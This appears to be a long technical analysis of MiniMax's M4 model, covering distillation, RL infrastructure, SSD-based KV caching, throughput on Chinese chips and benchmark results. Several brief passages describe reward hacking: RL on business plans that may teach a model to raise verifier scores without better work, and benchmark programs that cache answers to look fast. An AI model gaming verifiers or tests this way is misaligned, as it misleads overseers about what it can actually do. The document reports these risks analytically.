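The older approach is to have the specialists write solutions and train the student to imitate them. The student then trains only on situations that the specialists reach, so once it makes a mistake that no specialist would make, it has no example of how to recover. With on-policy distillation, the specialist gives feedback on the student's own mistakes.

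This also saves work, because the specialists don't have to run the tasks again in sandboxes, and they need to send back only one number per token instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 16 bits per number, the full probabilities for a 100,000-token attempt would take 40 gigabytes, while the single numbers would take 200 kilobytes. But the specialists have to be available, and at 4 bits per parameter, 28 models of M4's size take 38 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 270 Huawei 950DT chips if MiniMax loaded them all at once.

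Long attempts still take a lot of compute because the student has to write them. MiniMax started by training on only the first part of each attempt and lengthened that part when the student stopped improving. This works because a specialist can score the first thousand tokens without the rest of the attempt. Ordinary RL can't easily do this, since the verifier can score a payroll program only when it is finished.

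In MiniMax's tests on DeepSWE v1.1, ProgramBench and AutomationBench, the student came close to the specialists or slightly exceeded them, using about 40% of the GPU-hours that training on full attempts takes. A saving of this size is plausible even if the student needs about as many steps as training on full attempts does. For example, suppose 40% of steps use the first fifth of each attempt, 40% use the first two-fifths and 20% use whole attempts. With the same number of attempts in every step, this schedule would generate 44% as many tokens as training only on full attempts.

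The 40% covers only the distillation and leaves out MiniMax's earlier RL training of the specialists, which a single mixed run would not need in the same form. The three tests also cover only part of the work in the 28 tracks, and a student can match its teachers in programming while losing some skill in another domain.

MiniMax also lowered Muon's momentum, which determines how much earlier updates influence the current one, from 0.95 to 0.80. The average signal moved from about −0.060 to −0.048, a fifth closer to zero, where the student and the specialists would give the same probabilities. The specialists had given the student's tokens probabilities about 5.8% lower than the student did, and this difference shrank to about 4.7%.

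A momentum of 0.95 averages over roughly the last 20 steps, and one of 0.80 over the last five. The shorter average may suit this training better because the student's attempts change as it learns, so older updates correct mistakes it no longer makes. But a smaller gap in probabilities doesn't guarantee better results on tasks, because one wrong command can ruin a session while many differences in wording have no effect.

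Other researchers have found similar savings in much smaller models. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with three specialists, for mathematics, programming and following instructions. It trained the student on each attempt up to a randomly chosen point. One setting cut the time per update to 59.9% of the time needed for full attempts. The student did as well in programming as with full attempts and slightly better at following instructions, although the instruction test shared conversations with the training data. It did moderately worse on both mathematics tests.

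This supports the idea that the beginnings of attempts contain much of what a student needs, but also suggests that the savings may worsen results in some domains. A mathematical proof can go wrong at any line, so training on its later parts may matter as much as training on its opening.

The signal itself may also leave room for improvement. *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) proposes a method that focuses on how each teacher differs from the model it started from. In English and mathematics, it passed the ordinary method's best score after 100 steps, while the ordinary method took 195 steps to reach that score. Each step took 252 seconds instead of 198, but the method still used about a third less computing time on four Nvidia H100 chips, 28 chip-hours instead of 43. If this result holds at M4's scale, MiniMax could merge its next specialists with less computing time.

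### Keeping 10,000 chips at work

MiniMax's Forge system distributes attempts and training across the company's chips. *Forge* explains that the system's first version, built for M2.5, had to reconcile speed, stable training and the freedom to use any kind of agent. Standard interfaces let the system train a model inside an agent program without access to the program's internals.

Speed and stability conflict because tasks vary in length. One attempt may take ten minutes and another ten hours. If training waits for the slowest attempt, most chips sit idle. If it uses whichever attempts finish first, the model learns mainly from short and easy tasks.

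Forge's first version used a compromise called windowed FIFO (first in, first out). Suppose 1,000 attempts are queued in the order they started, and the window covers the oldest 300. Training can use any finished attempt in the window, but a finished attempt in 900th place has to wait. The window moves forward only as training uses the attempts at the front, so slow tasks can't fall behind forever. *The Impossible Triangle* (2026), a blog post about Forge, credits this method with 100% use of the chips. That can hardly be literally true, because the system also has to move data and recover from faults.

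The same post reports a 40-fold speedup from another technique, prefix tree merging, which processes text only once when several training examples share it. The payroll session shows how such a large speedup is possible. If each of its 50 steps becomes a separate example, the examples contain 5 million tokens in total, but only 149,000 when repeated text is counted once. Merging therefore cuts the work by a factor of 34. The saving would be far smaller for a task with one long answer and no shared history.

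With Forge V2.0, MiniMax extended RL to models of about 3 trillion parameters, a context of a million tokens and clusters of 10,000 accelerators. Faults are routine at this scale. If a chip fails once in 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure every five hours, or about five during a task that takes a day. According to the launch announcement, M4's RL also used on the order of a million sandboxes, which can fail too.

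MiniMax built fault tolerance into the training and generation software, the clusters and the sandboxes, so that a single failure no longer interrupts a run. It also coordinated the generation software more closely with RL scheduling.

Faults can distort what the model learns if the system restarts without recovering lost attempts. If 1% of running attempts fail every hour and the system discards them, it loses 1% of one-hour attempts but 21% of 24-hour attempts, so long tasks become underrepresented in the training data. Saving an attempt's progress and resuming it on another machine avoids this, but the system must restore the sandbox's files and running programs as well as the text.

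Using different chips adds another source of error, since they may round numbers differently and so give the same token slightly different probabilities. But it lets MiniMax generate attempts on Huawei's chips, which the company considers fast and cheap enough with M4's design to make large-scale RL affordable.

### Would more RL keep improving the model?

According to 橘AI, MiniMax has not seen the gains from RL level off and plans to raise RL compute from 20% to 50% of pre-training compute. If pre-training compute stays the same, RL compute would be 2.5 times as large, but total compute would rise by only 25%.

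The plan is reasonable even if returns diminish. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports long, log-linear improvement from RL, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. Suppose a doubling adds three points. Increasing RL from 20% to 50% of pre-training compute, or 1.3 doublings, would then add four points. The next four points would require increasing RL to 125% of pre-training compute, which would raise total training compute by 50%. The gains would not have levelled off, but each point would take much more compute.

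There is also evidence that post-training can make up for size. *Mach-Mind-4-Flash Technical Report* (Li Auto's Foundation Model Team, 2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that matches or surpasses models in the 100-billion class through better post-training alone. That model is much smaller than M4, though, and a larger model may have less to gain from post-training.

Rising scores show that RL still helps, but using the same compute for more pre-training might help more. To find the best split between the two, MiniMax would have to train several models with the same total compute and different shares of RL. It could start with small models, although its experience with hybrid attention shows that results from small models do not always hold at a larger scale.

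Progress may also be uneven across domains. RL works best where a verifier can distinguish good work from bad, as in programming. Business plans are harder to score, and doubling RL there may mostly teach the model to raise its verifier scores without writing better plans. An average over many tests could keep rising while some domains don't improve.

Anthropic has also given RL a larger role, according to 橘AI, which cites the company as saying that people overestimate how much compute frontier models need and that most of its Claude training this year took less than 10²⁶ operations. M4's training run was probably below that level too, since reaching it, even with RL included, would take about 210 trillion pre-training tokens, seven times the 30 trillion in the example above. The company with more chips still has an advantage, because it can try more ideas before it settles on a final run.

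IT之家 reported within days of M4's release that MiniMax was already developing M4.1. If M4.1 keeps M4's base model, as its version number suggests, and differs mainly in how much RL it receives, comparing the two on the same tests would show the value of RL far more clearly than comparing M3 with M4, which differ in almost every respect.

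## Throughput measurements on Huawei and T-Head chips

MiniMax designed M4 for the chips that Chinese companies can get. US export controls keep Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, out of China. In January 2026 the US government began to review licences for the older H200 case by case, but the H200 performs poorly on models of M4's size. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* tested both chips with Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model. At the same speed for each user, a GB300 processed 169 times as many tokens as an H200.

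China also restricts imports of Nvidia chips, separately from its draft controls on AI exports. The US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) described this as circumventing both US and Chinese rules. *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* (James, 2026) reported that Moonshot's own disclosures pointed to export-grade Nvidia chips, made to meet US limits, and to a second, unnamed supplier. Three other large buyers, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, were moving their chip budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to a TechNode headline in late November.

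Chinese chipmakers also lack HBM, which US controls have covered since December 2024. 快科技's *仅0.6%成本绕过HBM卡脖子 国产大模型MiniMax开源MFlashKV优化技术* (2026) compares the prices of HBM, ordinary server memory (DRAM) and SSDs. The last column shows the cost of storing M4's KV cache for a million tokens (17.4 GB) at these prices.

| Storage | Price per GB | One million-token cache |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | $1.25 | $22 |
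| DRAM | $10–34 | $174–592 |
| HBM | $220 | $3,828 |

### The chips, and two figures for the same gap

Huawei announced the Ascend 950DT in September 2025 and scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026. The table compares its published specifications with Nvidia's for the GB300. Peak arithmetic speed is in quadrillions of operations per second.

| | Huawei 950DT | Nvidia GB300 | 950DT as a share |
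|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 144 GB | 288 GB | 50% |
| HBM bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 50% |
| Peak arithmetic, 8-bit | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Peak arithmetic, 4-bit | 2 | 15 | 13% |

The launch announcement puts the 950DT's computing power at 13% of the GB300's, while Leiphone puts it at about 20%. Both are right. As the last two rows show, MiniMax's figure matches the chips' 4-bit peaks and Leiphone's matches their 8-bit peaks. The percentages differ because going from 8-bit to 4-bit doubles the Huawei chip's speed but triples the Nvidia chip's.

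MiniMax also runs M4 on the Zhenwu M890 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company. It uses a SuperNode, a large group of M890s linked fast enough to work as one machine. MiniMax's published throughput figure is for the 950DT, so it doesn't measure how well M4 runs on the M890.

The 950DT's weakness in arithmetic matters less for generating text than it appears to in the table. Decoding depends mostly on memory, and the Huawei chip has half as much as the GB300. M4's sparse attention, MSA2, already keeps the KV cache small, and MFlashKV moves most of it out of HBM.

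### How MFlashKV works

Suppose a user sends M4 the 50,000-token payroll specification and asks about overtime on public holidays. MFlashKV uses some chips for prefill and others for decoding, as 东方财富网's *MiniMax开源MFlashKV* (2026) explains. The answer then comes about like this:

1. The prefill chips read the specification and compute its keys and values. The system stores these on SSDs in blocks of 16 tokens, or 4 kilobytes each.
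2. A decoding chip keeps the small index keys for the whole specification in HBM, plus the "hot" blocks that it uses often.
3. While the chip works on layer 20, the index chooses the 128 blocks that layer 22 will read.
4. The chip checks which of them are already in HBM and requests the rest directly from the SSDs, without waiting for the server's main processor to do it.
5. The blocks arrive while the chip is still computing. When it reaches layer 22, it can start on the attention step at once.

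For a user with a million tokens of text, sparse attention reads at most 36 MB from the SSDs for each token of the answer. Full attention would have to read all 17.4 GB each time, which would be impractical.

The 36 MB needed for each token consists of 8,704 separate blocks, 128 for each of 68 layers. If a chip produces 1,589 tokens per second, as in MiniMax's main test, and finds none of the blocks in HBM, it has to make 13.8 million reads and transfer 57 GB per second. According to StorageReview, a new drive controller from ScaleFlux reaches up to 28 GB per second with sequential data, which is much easier to read than scattered 4-kilobyte blocks. If 90% of the blocks are in HBM, the chip needs only 1.4 million reads and 5.7 GB per second, which a single fast drive can supply. MFlashKV therefore depends on consecutive tokens using many of the same blocks.

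### When the SSDs would slow M4 down

At 100 tokens per second, M4 has 10 milliseconds for each token, or 0.15 milliseconds for each layer. Choosing blocks two layers ahead gives the drives about 0.3 milliseconds to read them. A flash drive typically completes a small read in around 0.1 milliseconds, which leaves some slack, but not much if the drive is busy.

Even rare slow reads can cause frequent delays, because a chip generates tokens for many users in parallel and one missing block delays them all. In the example with 90% of blocks in HBM, a chip serving 16 users makes about 13,900 reads per round of tokens. If one read in 10,000 arrives late, three out of four rounds will have at least one delay.

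Decoding slows down if the index keeps switching between distant parts of the text, because more blocks have to be read from the SSDs. If the index selects irrelevant blocks, M4 generates text just as fast but its answers get worse, and throughput tests don't measure answer quality.

The system offers little benefit for very short outputs. If the user wants a one-word answer about the payroll specification, almost all the work is prefill. The system still writes 0.87 GB of keys and values to the SSDs and may never read most of them again.

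All this writing wears out flash memory. ScaleFlux advertises drives for KV caches that can take 7 to 10 full rewrites a day. M4's cache is small enough that endurance may not be a serious problem. If a drive receives the keys and values of 10,000 new tokens per second, it has to write 15 terabytes a day, which is about two full rewrites of a common 7.68-terabyte drive.

### What the MFlashKV tests found

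快科技 reports that M4 with its cache on SSDs reached 99.3% of the throughput it had with everything in HBM, but also that it produced 39% more output than with HBM alone. These results seem contradictory, probably because the first test compared the two systems under the same load, while in the second each took as many requests as it could hold. Moving the cache to SSDs frees HBM for more users, though it doesn't make the chip faster.

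The storage company MinIO reports the same pattern for a similar system it sells. According to *What is MemKV?*, the system let chips complete up to 3.4 times as much work once the caches no longer fitted in HBM, but reduced throughput somewhat before that point. So MFlashKV should help most with many long agent sessions and least with short chats.

The median time per token in MiniMax's test was 14.2 milliseconds, about the same as with HBM alone. The median doesn't reflect occasional long delays, which are the main danger with SSDs. A time of 14.2 milliseconds per token corresponds to 70 tokens per second for each user, so this test ran at a different setting from the main measurement, which was at 100 tokens per second.

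MiniMax's claimed cost saving of 99.4% is only the difference in price per gigabyte between SSD and HBM. The index keys have to stay in HBM, and for a million tokens they take up about 2.2 GB, which costs $484. The whole cache would then cost about $506 with MFlashKV and $4,312 without it, a saving of 88%. The hot blocks reduce that saving further.

Outsiders can now check some of this, because on 7 December MiniMax published the part of MFlashKV that reads from and writes to the SSDs. On the 950DT, the public version works with drives in the same machine, whereas the full system can also use drives elsewhere in the data centre.

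### The comparison with Kimi K3.1 on GB300

In MiniMax's main result, M4 produces 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT when every user receives 100 per second. The company says this is three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on the GB300, which would put Kimi at about 530 tokens per second. 中国基金报's *逆市拉升，MiniMax一度涨超45%* (2026) reports the same comparison and describes the deployment on the 950DT as a first.

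*MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) describes the result as parity with rival models on the GB300. Both descriptions can be true. MiniMax compared M4 with several models, and M4 may have matched some of them while running three times as fast as Kimi.

The comparison changes the model and the chip together:

| Tokens per second per chip | Huawei 950DT | Nvidia GB300 |
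|---|---|---|
| M4 | 1,589 | No published result |
| Kimi K3.1 | No published result | About 530 |

Running M4 on the GB300 would separate the effect of the model's design from that of the chip. The GB300 has twice the memory bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT, so if bandwidth is the limit, M4 should reach about 3,200 tokens per second. M4's design would then account for a sixfold speedup over Kimi's, which running on the 950DT cuts in half. If 8-bit arithmetic is the limit, M4 could reach nearly 8,000 tokens per second. Either result would show that M4 is an efficient model and that the 950DT is slower than the GB300.

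Someone will probably measure M4's throughput on Huawei and T-Head chips once the weights are public. Nvidia has already optimised M3 for Blackwell Ultra, the chip type in the GB300, and describes the work in *Deploy Long-Context Reasoning and Agentic Workflows with MiniMax M3*.

### What SemiAnalysis counts as a token

The Kimi figure is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's published results. For Kimi K3, the version before K3.1, SemiAnalysis lists 11,814 tokens per second per GB300 at 107 tokens per second per user. That is 22 times the 530 implied by MiniMax's comparison and seven times M4's result on the 950DT.

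The two companies are almost certainly counting different tokens. SemiAnalysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents, so most of the input is cached history. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* gives costs per million total tokens, which suggests that its throughput figures include input. The test had about 48 requests running at once, each producing 107 tokens per second, for a total output of about 5,136 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis lists more than twice that, 11,814, for a single chip, so most of those tokens must be input.

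MiniMax's figure covers only output, so it needed an output figure for Kimi as well. The conversion depends heavily on how much of the traffic is output:

| Output as a share of all tokens | Kimi K3 output per GB300 | M4's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in the payroll session | 118 | 13 times |
| 4.5%, which gives MiniMax's ratio | 530 | 3 times |
| 10% | 1,181 | 1.3 times |

These numbers are for Kimi K3, and K3.1 may be faster or slower. Judging by them, a factor of three is plausible, but it could easily be quite different with another mix of input and output.

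MiniMax and SemiAnalysis may also have counted chips differently. MiniMax gives throughput for decoding. If it divided M4's output by the decoding chips alone, while SemiAnalysis divided Kimi's by all chips, including those used for prefill, the comparison favours M4. With one prefill chip for every two decoding chips, counting both kinds would lower M4's figure from 1,589 to 1,059 per chip, which is twice Kimi's figure instead of three times.

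Throughput also depends on context length, precision and cache reuse. SemiAnalysis ran Kimi K3 at 4 bits on sessions whose context grew with every step. By comparison, high throughput would be easier to reach if M4 was tested on short texts, and harder if it ran at 8 bits.

The test date also matters, because SemiAnalysis reruns its measurements as the software improves. Its August ranking put the GB300 at 8,047 tokens per second, with 50 per user. The chip comparison puts it at 11,814, with 107 per user, even though a chip's total output normally falls when each user gets faster service. Newer software is the most likely reason for the increase, and MiniMax's ratio would shrink if it used an older result.

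### Why the speed for each user matters

A chip can process more tokens if it serves many users together, but each of them then waits longer for the next token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calls the speed for each user interactivity and describes it as one of two goals that every system has to balance. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* shows how steep the tradeoff is on the B300, a close relative of the GB300:

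| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|
| 30 | 7,855 |
| 50 | 6,083 |
| 75 | 4,650 |
| 100 | 4,051 |
| 150 | 2,075 |
| 200 | 2,027 |

MiniMax published its comparison at a single speed, so M4's lead could be larger or smaller at 50 or 150 tokens per second per user. Artificial Analysis measured 146 tokens per second through M4's API. If M4's throughput on the 950DT falls as quickly as Kimi's does on the B300 as speed rises, each chip would produce only about 800 tokens per second at that speed.

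### How much of the chip M4 uses

With 66 billion active parameters, M4 needs 132 billion operations per token, not counting attention:

1,589 tokens per second × 132 billion = 210 trillion operations per second

This is 21% of the 950DT's 8-bit peak, or 10% of its 4-bit peak. Attention over a 100,000-token text would raise the first figure to about 25%. Such numbers are normal for decoding, where chips spend much of their time fetching data.

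Memory bandwidth is a tighter limit. At 100 tokens per second for each user, a chip serves about 16 users and has 10 milliseconds for each round of tokens, enough to read 40 GB from HBM. With hundreds of users, every round uses nearly all of M4's experts, so the chips together have to read all the weights, which take up 1.37 terabytes at 4 bits. Reading that much in 10 milliseconds requires at least 35 chips. With 64 chips, it would take a little over half of each round. M4 is run on SuperNodes partly because it needs so many chips.

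By the same calculation, the index keys alone for 16 users with a million tokens each come to 35 GB, which takes almost 9 of the 10 milliseconds to read. With 64 chips, that would not leave enough time to read the weights. Unless M4 writes several tokens in each round through speculative decoding, MiniMax's test must have used much shorter texts or far more chips.

*China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports a larger gain, also described by Yan, who said at the event for business partners that M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. MiniMax can hardly have redesigned and retrained a model of this size in that time, so most of the gain probably came from better software. If so, the size of the gain mainly reflects how slowly M4 ran on these chips at first.

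### Which chips did which work

Reports that M4 "runs on Huawei chips" do not mean that MiniMax trained it on them. *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (科创板日报, 2026) mentions only inference, or running the finished model, on the 950DT and the M890. Chi and Xu open an article about models trained on Chinese chips with M4, but the models they list as trained that way come from other companies.

| Stage | What MiniMax has disclosed | Most likely chips |
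|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Several chip platforms, without names | Nvidia chips, perhaps with older Chinese ones |
| RL, generating attempts | Several platforms; the 950DT makes large-scale RL cheaper | A mix that includes Chinese chips |
| RL, adjusting parameters | Specialists trained on several clusters | Unclear |
| Inference | 950DT and M890 | Both, and possibly Nvidia chips |

For several platforms, the evidence is a remark in the launch announcement that M4 hit the "power wall" in pre-training, RL and inference. A chip hits this wall when it draws as much electricity as it safely can. The remark suggests MiniMax kept its chips busy, though power consumption does not measure useful work.

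The 950DT's schedule nearly rules it out for pre-training. Huawei planned the chip for the fourth quarter of 2026, and MiniMax released M4 in early December after months of RL, which could start only after pre-training. MiniMax's earlier work also points to Nvidia, whose H800 chips the company used to train M1 with RL and to measure the speed of MSA.

Chinese chips can handle pre-training, though. Chi and Xu report that China Telecom trained a 285-billion-parameter model from start to finish on 8,192 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips, and that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. MiniMax could have used such chips for part of M4's pre-training, but it has not said that it did.

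RL is a form of training, but most of the work is generating attempts, which is the same inference task as answering customers. So if MiniMax used the 950DT for RL, the chip helped train M4 even if it never computed a parameter update.

### DeepSeek's results on the same family of chips

Unlike MiniMax, DeepSeek has published figures from real customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. According to Chi and Xu, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and a single user then received 138 tokens per second.

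The wait can be that short for so much text only if the servers hold most of it in their cache. Prefilling 98,000 new tokens with M4 would take 13 quadrillion operations, or 13 seconds on one 950DT at its 8-bit peak. V4.1 Flash may need far fewer operations, but caching must still account for most of the speed.

DeepSeek's figures measure the speed for one user and MiniMax's measure the total for one chip, so they don't show which company uses the chips better. Revenue allows a rough comparison. Each Ascend card earned DeepSeek about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. At 1,589 tokens per second, a 950DT running M4 generates 5.7 million tokens an hour, which sell for 114 yuan in China. MiniMax would also charge for input, but it would have to pay for the prefill chips, and no service is fully loaded all day. DeepSeek's revenue figure comes from actual operation, so it is better evidence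 that the chips can support a business.

### Can efficiency make up for fewer and weaker chips?

China's computing capacity for AI reached 2,592 quintillion operations per second at the end of September, up 146% in a year, according to Chi and Xu. That equals the combined peak of about 520,000 GB300s if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or roughly a million if it refers to 16-bit.

M4's efficiency helps most with decoding, which includes serving customers and generating attempts for RL. MFlashKV doesn't speed up pre-training, where the chips process text in bulk and are limited by arithmetic speed. If pre-training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, as in the earlier example with 30 trillion tokens, 10,000 chips running at 40% of their 8-bit peak would take one week with GB300s and five weeks with 950DTs.

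The effect on a company's total computing power for research is therefore modest. Suppose RL and evaluation take 35% of that computing power, and 70% of their share goes into generating text. Making generation three times as fast would free 16% of the total. This is useful, but China's capacity grew by a factor of two and a half in a single year.

The behaviour of Chinese companies also suggests that efficiency is only a partial substitute. Yan called limited computing power the biggest constraint on M4 and cited it as the reason for rating the model just 50 points. If the US accusations are correct, Moonshot took considerable legal risks to get Blackwell chips for its own models.

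Companies with better chips can also copy most of what MiniMax did, because the design of MSA2 and part of MFlashKV are public. At these prices, HBM costs 176 times as much as SSD storage, so moving the cache to SSDs would also save money for companies that use Nvidia's chips. MiniMax's methods let a Chinese company do more with each chip, but they narrow the gap with foreign competitors only until those competitors adopt them.

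## Benchmark results from MiniMax and from independent testers

According to MiniMax's launch announcement, M4 is among the best Chinese and open-source models on most tasks in seven domains: coding, expert knowledge, recursive self-improvement, chip design, finance and business, design, and computer use. Its closest competitor among those models is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### MiniMax's table of 30 benchmarks

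The technical report compares M4 with its rivals on 30 benchmarks. According to *MiniMax M4 출시*, M4 scored higher than every open-weight model on 27 of them, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led on the other three.

If M4 and Kimi were equally good and each test were a coin toss, M4 would win 27 or more of the 30 tests about four times in a million, so luck can't explain the result. The choice of tests could. A company that ran 60 tests on two equal models and won half of them could still choose 30 to publish that showed 27 wins and three losses. It could also produce such a table unintentionally, because companies tend to measure the skills they train for.

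Some scores in the table aren't directly comparable. On Code Arena, M4's score comes from an automated evaluation, while the competing models' scores come from human votes. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes from a different set of tasks. And M3.1 Flash, which graded two of the finance tests, may give higher scores to the kind of answer that MiniMax trains its models to give. MiniMax could check this by having another company's model regrade a sample.

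Scores for coding agents also depend on the harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that companies publish scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling. Scores published as of September placed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in agentic coding, but Marie did not take this ranking at face value.

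The number of attempts alone can change a score greatly. If a model has a 33% chance of solving each task and the tester counts the best of three independent attempts, it will score about 70%. The real gain would be smaller, because a model that fails a hard task once will often fail it again.

Outside testing supports one row of MiniMax's table, M4's score of 33.0 on FrontierCode-AA 2.0. IT之家 reports the same score, 33%, from Artificial Analysis. The coding company Cognition created FrontierCode to test whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's changes, and FrontierCode-AA is Artificial Analysis's version. MiniMax probably took the number from Artificial Analysis, so both reports likely rely on a single measurement that MiniMax did not make.

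### What tests of self-improvement and chip design ask for

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI. Tests in this area usually give a model an AI research or engineering task with a measurable result, such as speeding up a training program or reducing a small model's errors within a fixed amount of compute.

MiniMax published scores for M3 on two tests of related skills. LabIndex, a directory of AI models, lists 34.8 on SWE-fficiency, in which a model has to make existing software run faster without breaking it, and 28.8 on KernelBench Hard, in which it writes fast programs for AI chips. A program can appear very fast if it stores the answer from one run and returns it in the next, so the checker has to change the inputs between runs.

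A model can score well on such a test and still do little to speed up AI research. If it doubles the speed of a program that takes up 10% of a training run, the whole run becomes only 5% shorter. In research, the model must also work out which program is worth improving, a choice that a benchmark's designers normally make in advance.

In a typical chip-design test, the model receives a description of a circuit and writes code for it in a language such as Verilog. Software then simulates the circuit and compares its output with the correct results. Harder tests may also measure the circuit's size, power use and maximum speed.

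A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, so a simulator can try them all. For two 64-bit numbers there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the simulator can only try a sample. A model could therefore pass with a circuit that fails on rare inputs, which would be an expensive mistake in a real chip. Engineers use mathematical proofs to rule out such errors, and a test is more convincing if it also requires a proof.

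### How M4 scored 47 on the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis calculates its index as a weighted average of nine tests:

index = Σ (weight of test *i*) × (score on test *i*)

Terminal-Bench 4.1, Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode-AA test agents on technical work. HLE-Diamond has expert questions from many disciplines, CritPt has problems from physics research, and AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge. AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf also count towards the company's separate indexes for finance and business operations.

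IT之家 reported these results on 5 December, two days after M4's release. GLM-5.4 comes from Zhipu and Qwen4 Max from Alibaba.

| | M4 | M3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.4 | Qwen4 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 47 | 19 | 47 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 56% | 2% | 68% | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 43% | Under 1% | – | – | – |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 33% | – | 25% | 28% | 26% |

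M4 and Kimi have the same index score but different strengths. Kimi is 12 points ahead on Terminal-Bench, and M4 is 8 points ahead on FrontierCode. If all nine tests had equal weight, these two differences together would put Kimi less than half a point ahead in the index.

Kimi's lead on Terminal-Bench is also less likely to be due to chance than M4's 5-point lead over GLM-5.4 on FrontierCode. If each test had 200 tasks, the difference between two models' scores would have a standard error of almost 5 points. M4's lead would be about one standard error, which is weak evidence, and Kimi's would be about two and a half. Running each task several times would make the scores more precise.

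Much of M4's 28-point gain over M3 comes from command-line tasks. If all the tests were weighted equally, its improvement on the two terminal tests would account for nearly 11 of the 28 points.

AutomationBench may also have become a somewhat easier test for M4, because MiniMax used a version of it to check how well its specialist models had merged. When developers repeatedly choose the settings that do best on a test, the score tends to rise faster than the ability it measures, even if the model never saw the questions in training. Other companies use public benchmarks in the same way, so this may not give M4 an advantage over its rivals.

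Index scores are comparable only within one version. LabIndex lists M3 at 44 on version 4.1 of the index and 19 on version 5, so comparing M4's 47 with the older score would wrongly suggest that MiniMax had gained only three points in six months. The same is true of Terminal-Bench. MiniMax reported 66.0 for M3 on the older version 2.1, according to SemiAnalysis, but M4's 56% on version 4.1 is a much better result.

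### Why M4 is both 12th and 41st

In its review, 橘AI ranked M4 12th on the Intelligence Index with a score of 47, behind 11 closed models and level with Kimi. Artificial Analysis's own page for M4 lists the same score but ranks it 41st out of 99.

The 99 are models in M4's price class. Artificial Analysis compares a proprietary model with all models, open or closed, in the same price range. To find the range, it assumes three input tokens for every output token:

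(3 × $0.80 + 1 × $3.10) / 4 = $1.375 per million tokens

That puts M4 in the most expensive class, which starts at $1 and has a median index score of 43.

M4's 12th place probably comes from a shorter list. Artificial Analysis's charts show 30 of the 777 models in its catalogue, while the ranking by class includes many more. The catalogue seems to count versions and reasoning levels separately, since Kimi's 47 is for its highest level. If each of the 11 closed models had three or four entries, they would fill the 40 places above M4.

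M4's rank will change again once MiniMax publishes the weights. Artificial Analysis compares open-weight models only with other open-weight models of similar size, and M4 would join the group with more than 150 billion parameters. If no stronger open model appears before then, M4 would move from 41st to joint first without any change in its score.

### What a task costs

IT之家 reported that a task in the Intelligence Index costs an average of $1.74 with M4 and $3.68 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. M4 matches Kimi's overall score at 47% of the cost.

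A customer could run M4 twice for the price of one attempt by Kimi. If the two attempts succeeded independently, at least one would pass a Terminal-Bench task 81% of the time, compared with 68% for a single attempt by Kimi. The actual gain would be smaller, because M4 would often fail the same task twice. The customer would also need a reliable way to tell which attempt had worked.

Compared with the whole price class, M4 is not as cheap as its price list suggests. It wrote 143 million tokens during the tests, twice the median:

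| | Output tokens | Price per million | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 143 million | $3.10 | $443 |
| Class median | 71.1 million | $10.00 | $711 |

M4's price per token is 69% below the median, but its total output costs only 38% less. (The second row combines two separate medians, so it may not match any actual model.) Artificial Analysis ranks M4 38th of 98 on cost per task.

Most of the $1.74 pays for input. Even if M4 wrote continuously at 146 tokens per second for the average 16.9 minutes per task, its 148,000 output tokens would cost only 46 cents. That leaves at least $1.28 for input, or 74% of the bill, similar to the 70% in the payroll session. If the harness sends reasoning back to the model at every later step, that reasoning is billed as output and then again as input.

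Caching matters even more. At the normal input price, the 13.9 billion input tokens in the tests would cost $11,120, but they would cost only about $1,000 if 97% were cached, as in the payroll session. Customers whose agents keep changing the beginning of the prompt can't reuse the cache, so they may pay far more than the index suggests.

### What a task takes in time

M4 takes 16.9 minutes per task, while the median for comparable models is 12.9. The main cause is the number of tokens it writes, not its speed. If M4 wrote only the median number of tokens at its current speed, and time fell in proportion, a task would take about 8.5 minutes.

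Artificial Analysis lists "max" as M4's default reasoning effort. Customers may be able to save time and money with a lower setting, but M4 might not score 47 there. MiniMax found in its own training experiments that it could cut output by about 20% without worse results on one programming test.

A single user's comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows the same combination of low cost and long waits. As 智东西 reported in *重回牌桌，手握王炸，MiniMax用M4打了翻身仗* (2026), the user asked both models to make a beach volleyball game in pixel style:

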